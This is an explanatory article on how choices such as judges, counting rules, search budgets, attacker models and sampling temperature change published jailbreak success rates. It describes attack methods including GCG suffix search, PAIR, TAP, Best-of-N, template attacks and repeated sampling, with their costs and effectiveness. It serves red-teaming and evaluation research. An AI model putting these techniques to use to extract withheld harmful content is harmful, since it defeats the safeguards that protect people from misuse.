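# How experimental settings change published jailbreak results for language models

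## What does a jailbreak success rate measure?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give an answer its developers trained it to withhold, such as instructions for a crime. Researchers who publish a jailbreak usually report its strength as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which a judge decides that the attack succeeded. Developers of defenses report the same figure, where lower is better, and benchmarks use it to rank models. An ASR depends not only on the attack and the model but also on how the experimenters generate, grade and count the answers.

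The ASR can depend heavily on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into four languages that are rare in training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and sent them to three small models. The ASR averaged 96.0% when any answer without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model graded the answers for useful content. The authors read one model's answers and found that most merely translated the request back into English, so they neither refused the request nor helped with it.

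### One request through the test

*Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) splits a jailbreak test into three stages: assembling the requests, running the attack, and evaluating what the model writes. A base request is a harmful request in its original wording, such as one for a phishing email. That request probably comes from a public collection such as AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful instructions. Experimenters often run only part of a collection to save computing time, and *Position* cites papers that tested 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests. The choice of requests affects the result because models refuse some more readily than others.

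The attack turns the base request into the text sent to the target model, the model under attack. The simplest method is a fixed template, a prewritten text (often a fictional scene or a role to play) with a gap for the request. The attack uses the same template for every request, so it needs no search.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) instead appends a suffix of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At each step, it swaps tokens in the suffix to make the model more likely to begin its answer with a preset, compliant opening. It chooses the swaps using the model's gradients, which indicate how a change in the input would alter the output. Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights, but an attacker can try the finished suffix on another model too.

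Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) doesn't require access to the target model's weights. A second language model, the attacker model, rewrites the request and then revises it based on the target's answer. This process repeats, often in several parallel searches, until a judge classifies an attempt as successful or the search reaches its limit.

Repeated sampling sends a request many times, either unchanged or with random changes. This can work because a model that picks its words with some randomness may refuse on most tries and comply on one.

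*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks, sorts attacks partly by how they search. A fixed template usually yields a single prompt, sampling tries many independent variants, and PAIR uses the target's response after every attempt. The kind of search affects how many answers the target model gives before anyone computes a success rate.

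Software wraps the rewritten request in a chat template, the fixed markers and spacing that turn a conversation into the text a model reads. It often puts a system prompt in front, which contains instructions from the developer or the experimenter. The target model then computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one, repeating this until the answer ends or reaches a length limit. Temperature controls how random each pick is. At temperature 0, which usually means greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, the model can refuse a phishing request on one try and draft the email when given the same request again. Nguyen and colleagues ran two of their target models at temperature 0.8 and the third at 0.6, so results in the same table can differ in temperature as well as model.

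A judge labels each answer 1 for success or 0 for failure. The judge may be a person, a word list, a classifier or a language model with written criteria, and these don't all test for the same thing. A word list checks only that the answer contains no known refusal phrase. A classifier gives a risk score, and the experimenter chooses the score above which an answer counts as harmful.

Some attacks also use a judge while they run, to decide which draft to keep and when to stop. Nguyen and colleagues used the same language model to steer PAIR and to grade its final results. They list this as a limitation of their study, because a search can end up with answers that score well with that judge but are useless.

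### From labels to a rate

Suppose the test has n base requests, q₁ to qₙ. Let yᵢₖ be the target model's k-th answer to the attacked version of request qᵢ, and let J(qᵢ, yᵢₖ) be the judge's label, 1 or 0. If each request gets one answer, the result is the one-shot rate:

one-shot rate = (1/n) · Σᵢ J(qᵢ, yᵢ₁)

If each request gets K answers and one success among them is enough, the result is the best-of-K rate:

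best-of-K rate = (1/n) · Σᵢ max(J(qᵢ, yᵢ₁), …, J(qᵢ, yᵢₖ)), with k running up to K

Both are averages over requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks. But a request that succeeds on the first try counts the same in a best-of-K rate as one that succeeds once in several hundred tries.

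Allowing more attempts per request (a larger K) raises the success rate even if the attack itself is no better. If every attempt on a request succeeds independently with the same probability p, then all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01, that is 1% with one attempt, about 10% with 10, about 60% with 90 and about 98% with 392.

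The formula applies to one request at a time, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against using it with an average over requests that have different success rates. If one of 100 requests always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the one-shot and best-of-90 rates are both 1%, but the formula would predict a best-of-90 rate of 60%. If half the requests each succeed 2% of the time and the other half never succeed, the average one-shot rate is again 1%, but the best-of-90 rate is about 42%. The formula also does not fit PAIR, because its later attempts build on the earlier ones.

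K could mean the number of answers the target model may produce or the number that are evaluated. In Nguyen and colleagues' PAIR runs, the target model could produce up to nine answers per request, and the final evaluation considered three of them. Another attack in the same study, which repeatedly rephrases the request, allowed 25 answers and submitted five for evaluation.

Papers also use other counting rules, often under the same name. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, count answers instead of requests and compare the result with a baseline without any attack. Across eight models, 11.08% of the answers to plain requests and 18.65% of the answers under attack violated the benchmark's safety standard. Counting the requests for which at least one attack worked could give a much higher figure from the same labels. The benchmark has 264 requests and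 reports on eleven attacks. If each attack worked on a different 24 requests, only 9% of the answers would be violations, but every request would count as broken.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a jailbreak prompt as a success only if all k independent evaluations come out harmful, which is much stricter than best-of-K. A prompt that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 3% chance of succeeding all five times.

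Papers can use the same label for different scoring rules. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one large comparison of jailbreaks used "Top-1" to mean the share of requests on which at least one variant of an attack worked. In the paper on GPTFuzzer, an attack that generates templates automatically, "Top-1" meant the success rate of the single template that did best across all requests. If two templates each worked on a different half of the requests, the attack would score 100% under the first definition and 50% under the second.

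### When two rates can be compared

In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity that a figure is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues explain the idea with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one survive for three years. Doctors who call the new treatment better are talking about future patients, and the trial's percentages estimate how those patients would fare. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other would be invalid, however many patients took part.

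A jailbreak success rate estimates the probability that a request from some population of harmful requests leads to an undesirable answer. To define that probability, experimenters have to state a criterion of success, the population of requests, and the conditions of the attack, including what the attacker knows, what they may change, and their budget. They also have to fix the counting rule, because the probability of success in one attempt differs from the probability of at least one success in 392 attempts. The experiment then approximates the criterion with a judge and the population with a finite list of requests.

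Chouldechova and colleagues say that ASRs can be meaningfully compared if two conditions hold. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the estimands, the quantities the ASRs are meant to measure. Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately measures its own estimand.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence comes from the 2023 paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings. The paper reported an ASR of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, against 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective. For Generation Exploitation, the researchers sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge. For GCG, they ran 500 steps and then generated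 one answer. So 0.89 is in effect a best-of-392 rate, while 0.31 is a one-shot rate. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have judged answers to 392 of the suffixes GCG produced during its run. Generation Exploitation might have won that test too, but we can't tell from the published rates.

Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar problem. A model may have a higher ASR on adult content than on hate speech only because the adult-content requests were milder. The two rates are comparable only if the requests reflect what real users ask or have been matched for difficulty.

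The choice of requests can make an ASR an invalid measure. One large comparison study listed ten requests under forbidden political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues checked them against the OpenAI policy the study cited. Complying with one of them would clearly have violated the policy. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A high ASR on such a list is weak evidence about safety, whatever the attack.

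It can also fail through the judge. Write α for the true probability of success, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR for its false positive rate, the share of harmless or failed answers that it wrongly counts as successes. The one-shot ASR then comes out on average at

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

and not at α. Take two models that both truly give in half the time, and a judge that labels 80% of the answers correctly on each. If the judge recognizes 90% of real successes on one model and wrongly passes 30% of failures, that model's ASR will average 60%. If the figures for the other model are 76% and 16%, its ASR will average 46%. A reader would see a gap of 14 points between two equally safe models, even though the experimenters used the same judge with the same overall accuracy throughout.

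These conditions apply to rates. A single harmful answer still proves that a weakness exists. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) from the conditions when its purpose is to find such examples without counting them.

### The settings behind a rate

The name of an attack covers a family of procedures. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, note that anyone who runs PAIR must choose the attacker model, one of three system prompts for it, the number of rounds and the number of parallel searches. GCG requires a suffix length, a number of steps and a random seed. A published ASR usually comes from one combination of these settings, with one choice of requests, target model and judge. The table lists the choices that can change the ASR.

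| Group | Settings | What they determine |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Source list and version; which requests, and how the experimenters chose them; kinds of harm and the policy that forbids them; language; overlap with the data behind the attack or defense | How hard the test is, and which population of requests the rate describes |
| Attack | Code version; templates and inserted examples; steps, rounds and parallel searches; attacker model; random seed; stopping rule and retries; access to weights, system prompt or decoding settings; whether the search ran on the target or on another model | How many chances the attack gets, and what kind of attacker it represents |
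| Target model | Exact version and test date; local machine or hosted service; numerical precision; tokenizer; chat template; system prompt; temperature and other sampling limits; maximum answer length; any surrounding filters | Which system the experimenters tested, and how much its answers vary |
| Judge | Word list, classifier or model version; written criteria; score formula and threshold; the judge's own temperature; how much of the answer it reads; treatment of unreadable verdicts; checks by people | What counts as success, and how often the label is wrong |
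| Counting rule | Requests or answers as the unit; K; which answers reach the final judge; one template for all requests or a choice for each; averaging over models, attacks or kinds of harm; baseline without an attack | The formula that turns labels into a percentage |

Some experimental settings affect the success rate more than others. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes two examples from *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark. The success rate of the GCG attack on OpenAI's GPT models had dropped to about 5% after the benchmark released its attack prompts, probably because of safety patches, so a rate reported without a test date can describe a system that no longer exists. By contrast, running some open models through a hosted service instead of a local machine changed the success rate by at most 1 to 3%.

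The choice of what to average can change a headline attack success rate (ASR) more than the choice of hosting did. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the mean ASR under keyword matching was 68.3% over eight attacks, but 62.1% when the average also included requests without any attack.

### Settings that a reader cannot see

Some papers don't report all of their settings. Beyer and colleagues report that many papers explain poorly, or not at all, how they selected their requests, and that some never specify how they judged the answers. Fang and colleagues found papers that left out decoding settings, retries or the way the software converts messages into text. The rule for counting successes is often missing too. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many definitions of ASR were ambiguous and that released materials often didn't include the code that computes it.

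The translation result at the start of this section has such a gap. According to the paper, all three judges scored the same answers, but the thesis it is based on does not fully specify which answers each judge received. Part of the difference between 96.0% and 2.7% could therefore come from differences in the answers they received. Other omissions are deliberate. Maple and colleagues at MLCommons withhold their attack prompts and detailed configurations to avoid helping attackers, and reserve the evidence for authorized auditors and trusted researchers.

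Other settings appear only in the code. Fang and colleagues had their agents rebuild five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the official code as well. The mean ASR was 66.5% from the papers alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with the 77.0% the papers had reported. The code included defaults that the papers had left implicit, such as longer role descriptions and strict answer formats. The 20-point gap is probably larger than it would be for a typical paper, since the five included attacks that had shown unusually large gains in the main experiment. Access to the code also does not guarantee a match, since the mean with the code was higher than the published one.

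The hardest problem to detect is an experiment that did not follow a setting stated in the paper. Chouldechova and colleagues encountered this when they repeated the Generation Exploitation experiments. One of the original settings restricts the model to the single most probable token, which should amount to greedy decoding and give the same answer every time, but the answers varied. The researchers ruled out a bug in their own code and suspected the low-precision number format and the splitting of the model across several graphics processors.

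Researchers widely agree that a GCG suffix should contain no special tokens, the control markers of the chat template, because the search should find only text that a user could send. Beyer and colleagues found that two widely used code bases, nanoGCG and HarmBench, often fail to filter these tokens out. A paper can therefore name standard software, describe the filter correctly and still count attacks that no user could carry out.

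Sometimes a reader can see that a paper's text doesn't match its experiment but can't tell what the experimenters ran. The thesis behind the study by Nguyen and colleagues gives a formula for the language-model judge that omits the conversion of two ratings from a 1–5 scale to a 0–1 scale. Without that conversion, the average rating is always at least 1, so every answer except a refusal would pass the stated threshold of 0.5 and count as a success. The reported scores lie between 0 and 1, which suggests that the code made the conversion, but Nguyen and colleagues write that this part of the code still needs verification.

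## How much do step counts and other attack settings change the result?

Most jailbreak attacks search for a prompt that works, and how long the experimenter lets them search can change which attack looks strongest. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ranked eight such attacks at several search budgets. PAIR came last when each attack could call the target model once per request, third with five calls and sixth with 100.

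### What happens in one step

GCG starts from a placeholder suffix, typically 20 tokens long. At each step, it computes gradients once to estimate which token swaps will help. These estimates are rough, so GCG samples a batch of candidate suffixes, each one token different from the current suffix, and runs the target model on every candidate to measure its actual effect. The best candidate becomes the suffix for the next step.

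Testing candidate suffixes takes most of the computation in a GCG attack. Beyer and colleagues calculate that a default run of 500 steps, with 512 candidates each, uses 256,000 forward passes (runs of the model on an input) and 500 backward passes (gradient computations) for a single request. According to *Faster-GCG* (2024), about 6% of the suffixes that GCG tests are ones it has already tried.

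In each round of PAIR, the attack revises the prompt once, the target answers in full, and the judge labels the answer. A GCG step doesn't need an answer from the target. A template attack has no steps of its own, but experimenters can give it a budget by trying a different template each time. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) did this with eight templates in *Risk Under Pressure*.

More steps can raise the success rate because the prompts may get better and because each new prompt gives the target model another chance to comply. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) separates these effects by comparing the success rate of each step's prompt with that of the first prompt. Only GCG's and PAIR's prompts improved consistently. Those from AutoDAN and BEAST, two other search attacks, improved on one model each, so on the other models a longer search could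 help only by adding attempts.

### The final prompt or any prompt

Experimenters can judge only the final prompt in a search, or count the attack as a success if any prompt tried along the way worked. Beyer and colleagues call these single-trial and many-trial evaluation. Papers on GCG usually use single-trial evaluation, while papers on PAIR usually use many-trial evaluation.

Later failures don't cancel an earlier success on a many-trial curve, so the curve never falls as steps increase, but the success rate of the current prompt can. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) points out that GCG does not progress steadily and that a step can leave it with a worse suffix. Even a suffix that scores well may fail, since the model can begin with the preset opening and then refuse. A GCG run could therefore jailbreak a model at step 180 and still count as a failure at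 step 250 if only the current prompt is counted.

Testing many attempts per request also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed answers would count an attack as successful on 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts, even if every attempt failed. After 250 attempts, the figure would be 92%. Both figures assume that the judge's mistakes are independent. Successive GCG suffixes differ by one token, so the answers and the mistakes will often repeat, and the real inflation should be smaller. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking successes by hand, especially in many-trial tests.

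Both ways of counting are valid, because they apply to different attackers. An attacker with a private copy of the model can try every suffix, but one using a commercial service may get blocked after sending hundreds of nearly identical prompts, so a single reliable prompt is more useful to them.

### GCG's success against its step count

GCG attacks that run for the same number of steps can differ in how well they search, depending on how they are implemented. Beyer and colleagues plotted GCG's many-trial ASR at every step against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection. The ASR reached 91% after 250 steps. In a second run, they left out an invisible token that Llama 2 places at the start of every answer, which is an easy mistake to make. GCG then had to compensate for the missing token, and its ASR reached only 63% after 250 steps.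 On a newer Llama model, the 250-step ASR ranged from 71% to 85% depending on other reasonable implementation choices.

They also argue that the usual settings make GCG look more wasteful than it is, because it gets much of its success in far fewer steps. But even the "default" isn't fixed. Their cost estimate assumes 500 steps, while their own experiments list 250 as the default. Other papers use still other budgets under the same names:

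| Experiment | GCG: steps × candidates | PAIR: parallel searches × rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues, cost estimate | 500 × 512 | up to 60 answers in all |
| Beyer and colleagues, own runs | 250 × 512 | 5 × 5 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 250 × 512 | 3 × up to 3 |
| Ehghaghi and colleagues | up to 10 × 128 | 1 × up to 10 |
| Maple and colleagues | not run | 1 × 1, 2 or 3 |
| He and colleagues | not run | 1 × up to 100 |

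The longest GCG search in the table tests 200 times as many candidates as the shortest. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that GCG broke one small model, Qwen3-4B, on 36% of requests, but they ran it for at most ten steps, so this figure is weak evidence of what a full run would do.

### Comparing attacks at the same budget

Beyer and colleagues propose that comparisons fix either the budget, to see which attack succeeds on more requests for the same effort, or the success rate, to see which attack needs less effort to succeed on, say, half of them. If neither matches, the comparison is usually meaningless, except when one attack succeeds more often and also takes less effort on every measure.

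A success rate published for one attack budget isn't enough to calculate the rate at another. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* describes success as a saturating exponential function of the attacker's resources, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. A single point on that curve doesn't determine how fast it rises or where it levels off.

He et al. limited every attack to 100 calls per request, counting each answer from the target model as one call and stopping at the first answer that the judge accepted. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models and GPT-4o, all at temperature 0. The table gives the mean ASR over the five models on the 100 JailbreakBench requests for five of the attacks.

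| Attack | How it searches | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | An attacker model rewrites the request and places it in another task | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP | An attacker model grows and prunes a tree of prompts | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | Random changes to the characters of the request | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
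| Rainbow Teaming | An attacker model builds up an archive of varied prompts | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| PAIR | An attacker model revises one prompt | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

TAP leads Best-of-N up to ten calls, ties with it at 30 and trails it at 100. The lead also reverses on HarmBench with the smaller Llama model, where TAP leads by 60.5% to 43.5% at five calls and Best-of-N leads by 96.0% to 91.5% at 100. A paper that tested only five calls and another that tested only 100 would publish opposite rankings, and both would be correct. But the gap at 100 calls is only nine requests out of 200, and He and colleagues warn against treating small gaps at a single budget as a ranking. How the curves change as calls increase is better evidence than which attack leads at 100 calls.

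A few fixed templates can also outperform a long search. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, has eight templates, so it needs at most eight calls. Its mean ASR on JailbreakBench was 91.2%, higher than that of every search except ReNeLLM after 100 calls.

Even with equal budgets, attacks can divide their calls differently. He and colleagues ran PAIR as one search of up to 100 rounds, while Beyer and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each and Nguyen and colleagues ran three of up to three. PAIR levels off early in the single long search, but we can't tell how much of that is due to PAIR itself and how much to the single starting point. Fang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the budget from each attack's own paper, because a common limit might stop an attack from working as intended. Their rates are useful for checking whether an attack reproduces,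 but less useful for ranking attacks.

### A changed budget that reversed a ranking

Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many attempts each was allowed. One attack, DeepInception, is a fixed science-fiction template. The other, rewriting, has the target model repeatedly rephrase the request. In the main test on Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepInception got one answer per request, while rewriting ran five searches of up to five rounds each. A language-model judge scored rewriting at 64% and DeepInception at 32%. When the researchers gave DeepInception five answers per request and cut rewriting to one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%.

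Rewriting led DeepInception by 32 points in the first test but trailed it by 50 points in the second. The second test changed both the number of answers and the number of separate searches for rewriting, so it is unclear which change lowered rewriting's score. The total work was also unequal, since rewriting makes extra calls to rephrase prompts and check for refusals. The second test used 50 requests and was run only once.

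If one search succeeds on 16% of requests, the best-of-K formula predicts about 58% for five independent searches, not far from the 64% in the main test. Losing four starting points might therefore be enough to explain the fall. A cleaner test would keep the limit at five answers and compare one search of five rounds with five searches of one round.

Another possible cause is the number of answers judged. In the main test, the judge evaluated only the final prompt of each rewriting search. If Nguyen and colleagues kept that rule, the judge evaluated one answer per request from rewriting and five from DeepInception, even though both attacks had the same limit on answers.

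### Variants of the same attack

Experimenters also choose attack settings other than the budget. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple and colleagues ran two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests under many settings and proposed two measures to go with the usual ASR.

The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best variant with the average one:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

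This measure is 0 if all variants do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds.

For PAIR, they combined the three published instruction templates for the attacker model with one, two or three rounds, which makes nine variants. They ran only one search at a time, so that parallel searches wouldn't blur the comparison. The results for Mistral-7B were:

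| Template | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 19% | 42% | 53% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% |
| Authority endorsement | 24% | 47% | 69% |
| At least one of the three | 48% | 75% | 88% |

The best of the nine variants broke 69% of requests and the mean was 39.7%, so VSM is (69 − 39.7) / 69 = 0.425. UC, the share of requests that at least one variant broke, was 88%. On Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, the best variant reached 75%, the mean was 51.6%, VSM was 0.312 and UC was 93%. Reporting only the 69% would leave out the weaker variants' results and the 19% of requests that only other variants broke.

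The second attack, bijection learning, teaches the target model a letter-substitution code through examples and then sends the request in that code. Maple and colleagues tested 36 variants, varying how many letters the code leaves unchanged and how many examples it gives. On Mistral-7B, the best variant reached 81%, the mean was 15.9%, VSM was 0.803 and UC was 100%.

### Do the two measures hold up?

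Both measures depend on which variants the experimenters include. Two thirds of the PAIR variants run for fewer than three rounds. Keeping only the three-round runs raises the mean to 59% and lowers VSM from 0.425 to 0.145, while the best rate stays at 69% and UC at 88%. Adding nine useless variants would raise VSM to 0.71 without changing the attack. The highest possible VSM rises with the number of variants, from 0.89 for nine to 0.97 for 36. Maple and colleagues ask for a mean "under an explicit variant distribution", but their own case studies weight every variant equally.

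The bijection results have a more basic problem. The best variant on each of the three target models leaves 26 letters unchanged. The alphabet has 26 letters, so these requests aren't encoded at all. The target model sees them in plain text after some teaching examples. Using the published grids, we can recalculate the results without the six unencoded variants:

| Target model | Variants | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | UC |
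|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | All 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 30 with encoding | 28% | 6.0% | 0.79 | at least 42% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | All 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30 with encoding | 4% | 0.6% | 0.85 | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 with encoding | 8% | 1.2% | 0.85 | 16% |

Most of the attack's apparent strength comes from the variants without encoding. The 81% on Mistral-7B may largely reflect how often that model answers a plain harmful request, but the tables include no baseline for plain requests. Removing these variants changes UC a great deal but barely changes VSM, because VSM measures the best rate relative to the mean, regardless of how high either is.

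UC also gives an attack more attempts. For bijection learning, it compares up to 36 tries per request with a single try by the best variant. Running one variant 36 times with fresh randomness would produce some of the same difference, but Maple and colleagues didn't run that control.

Their PAIR results suggest that this matters. They conclude that the templates are complementary, meaning that different templates break different requests. If the three templates succeeded independently, we would expect them to cover 49%, 79% and 93% of requests on Mistral-7B after one, two and three rounds, but they covered 48%, 75% and 88%. Coverage on Qwen3-0.6B is also slightly below what we would expect if the templates were independent. Some specialization could still exist, because requests that resist every template lower the coverage, but these figures can be explained without it.

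One objection to the proposal is that attackers will use the best variant, so the mean does not describe any real attack. Maple and colleagues accept that the best rate is the right summary of the strongest single configuration. They answer that a defender also needs to know which requests other variants can break. That is a good argument for reporting UC, provided the number of attempts is reported with it, but a weaker one for VSM. The full grid of results, which they also ask papers to publish, is more useful than either measure because readers can drop variants and recalculate, as in the table above.

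### The attacker model

The success of attacks such as PAIR and TAP depends on which model writes the prompts. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* covers more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models and finds that more capable models are better attackers. A low ASR with a weak attacker model is therefore poor evidence that the target would resist a stronger one.

Attacker models of the same size can give different results. He et al. replaced Qwen2.5-7B with Mistral-7B as the attacker and changed nothing else. On JailbreakBench, PAIR's mean ASR rose from 54.4% to 62.6%, while Rainbow Teaming's fell from 77.2% to 66.4%, moving it from above TAP to below it. With the new attacker model, AutoDAN lost 7 points on JailbreakBench but gained 21 on HarmBench, so no single correction for the attacker model would fit both benchmarks.

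Results for the other six attacks that use an attacker model changed by at most 5.1 points on HarmBench, which may be noise. Best-of-N's results also differ between the two tables, even though it has no attacker model to replace and the paper describes its results as repeated unchanged. Its mean ASR on HarmBench is 81.3% in one table and 78.4% in the other, and on one target it drops from 92.0% to 85.5%.

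### Counting the cost

To give attacks equal budgets, experimenters need a unit of measurement, and their choice can make the same attack's budget look small or large. If only the final prompt counts, GCG needs just one answer from the target, the fewest possible, but it is one of the attacks that use the most computation.

He and colleagues count calls to the target model. Every attack without access to the weights must make these calls, anyone can count them, and companies limit them or suspend accounts that send too many harmful requests. But this count leaves out the rest of an attack's computation. To break 60% of the JailbreakBench requests on the smaller Llama model, ReNeLLM needed one target call and an average of 17.5 calls to its attacker model, while PAIR needed 13 target calls and 7.1 attacker calls. ReNeLLM makes so many attacker calls because it checks whether each rewritten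 prompt is still harmful and tries again if it isn't. Those checks also use a model, and neither count includes them.

Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are basic arithmetic steps. They estimate a forward pass at 2NL, where N is the number of model parameters and L is the number of tokens, and a backward pass at twice that. They then add up the operations used by the target, the attacker model and the judge. Attacks with the same success rate can require very different amounts of computation. On the base version of Tulu 3, a model before safety training, all three of their attacks reached 100% success within ten steps, but to reach 50%, GCG needed about 59 trillion operations per request and the template attack about 9 trillion.

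Counting FLOPs also gives a more accurate comparison of attacks than counting forward passes. Beyer and colleagues estimate that a PAIR run takes 60,000 forward passes, about a quarter of GCG's 256,000. But each PAIR pass in their estimate produces one token, while a GCG pass processes the whole request and suffix, about 100 tokens in the experiments of Ehghaghi and colleagues. By the 2NL rule, GCG would therefore use about 400 times as much compute as PAIR with models of equal size. The true gap is smaller because the estimate leaves out the judge and the text that PAIR's models have to read.

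The ranking of target models can also depend on the compute budget. Qwen3-4B resisted PAIR better than its safety-trained version did at low budgets, but worse at high ones.

The absolute figures seem inconsistent, however. According to the paper, its judge has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens per verdict. By the paper's own formula, one verdict should take about 32 trillion operations, yet some of the reported totals, which should include the judge, are below 10 trillion. The large gap between GCG and the other attacks on bigger models is more reliable, because testing 128 candidates on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 180 trillion operations per step. For commercial models, outsiders usually don't know the parameter count, N, so they can't calculate FLOPs.

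Fang and colleagues plotted attack success rate against the mean number of tokens per query. They found that PAIR was successful but used many tokens, while ReNeLLM did well with far fewer. ReNeLLM also makes few calls to the target model, but it makes many to the attacker model.

Time is easy to measure but hard to compare across studies, because it depends on the hardware and on how many inputs the software processes at once. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran 200 requests on one type of graphics card, which took 0.5 to 1 hour with PAIR or the template attack and 3 to 10 hours with GCG.

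An attack's cost in money is the measure closest to what an attacker cares about. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Its examples are hacking tasks, but the same calculation applies to jailbreaks. In one example, a model solved a task in only 1.7% of runs, but at $3.81 per run, a success cost about $224, which many criminals could afford.

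For jailbreaks, the average cost would have to be broken down by request. If half the requests succeed easily and the other half never do, a low average hides the failures. The measure also matters less when a failed attempt has consequences, such as a suspended account. Irregular notes that a task that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and suggests reporting token counts as well, so that readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

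## How much do temperature and repeated sampling change the result?

Sending the same prompt repeatedly helps an attack only if the target model's answers vary, and temperature controls how much they vary. Temperature can have a very large effect on the best-of-K success rate, which counts a prompt as successful if any of K attempts succeeds, even though it often has little effect on the single-attempt rate.

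### What temperature does to the next token

Before the model picks a token, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The software divides the scores by the temperature T and turns them into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores, making the most probable token even more probable, while a temperature above 1 narrows them. The formula doesn't work at T = 0, so the software uses greedy decoding.

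Suppose a model is about to answer a harmful request and has only three possible first tokens. At temperature 1, it opens with a refusal 90% of the time, with a neutral phrase 8% of the time and with compliance 2% of the time. At other temperatures, the same scores give these probabilities:

| Temperature | Refusal | Neutral phrase | Compliance | At least one compliant opening in 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
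| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.05% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 94.6% | 4.6% | 0.8% | 56% |
| 1 | 90% | 8% | 2% | 87% |
| 2 | 69.1% | 20.6% | 10.3% | over 99.9% |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 adds about 2 percentage points to the chance that a single answer has a compliant opening, but 82 points to the chance that at least one of 100 answers does. Real answers have hundreds of tokens, so a model can still refuse after a compliant opening, and at high temperatures the text may stop making sense.

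A strong attack can reverse the effect of raising the temperature. If the attack gives compliance a 90% probability and refusal 2%, the model complies every time at temperature 0, 90% of the time at temperature 1 and 69% of the time at temperature 2. A higher temperature can therefore make weak attacks succeed more often and strong ones less often, and the average success rate across both may barely change.

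Two other settings limit which tokens the model can pick. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.9 would leave only the refusal, so the model would open with a refusal in all 100 answers. A top-k of 40 would leave all three options. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) reports that its search tool, BOA, found jailbroken answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model considerably more often under top-k than under top-p sampling. If a paper reports temperature but not these limits, readers therefore can't tell how much the answers could vary.

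### Why papers use different temperatures

Published attacks use different temperatures. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, list temperature 0 for PAIR, 0.7 for AutoDAN and 1 for LAA, an attack that uses the target's token probabilities to search for a suffix. They chose 0 for their own main tests so that differences between conditions wouldn't come from random token choices. Nguyen and colleagues wanted ordinary conditions of use, so they ran two models at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally.

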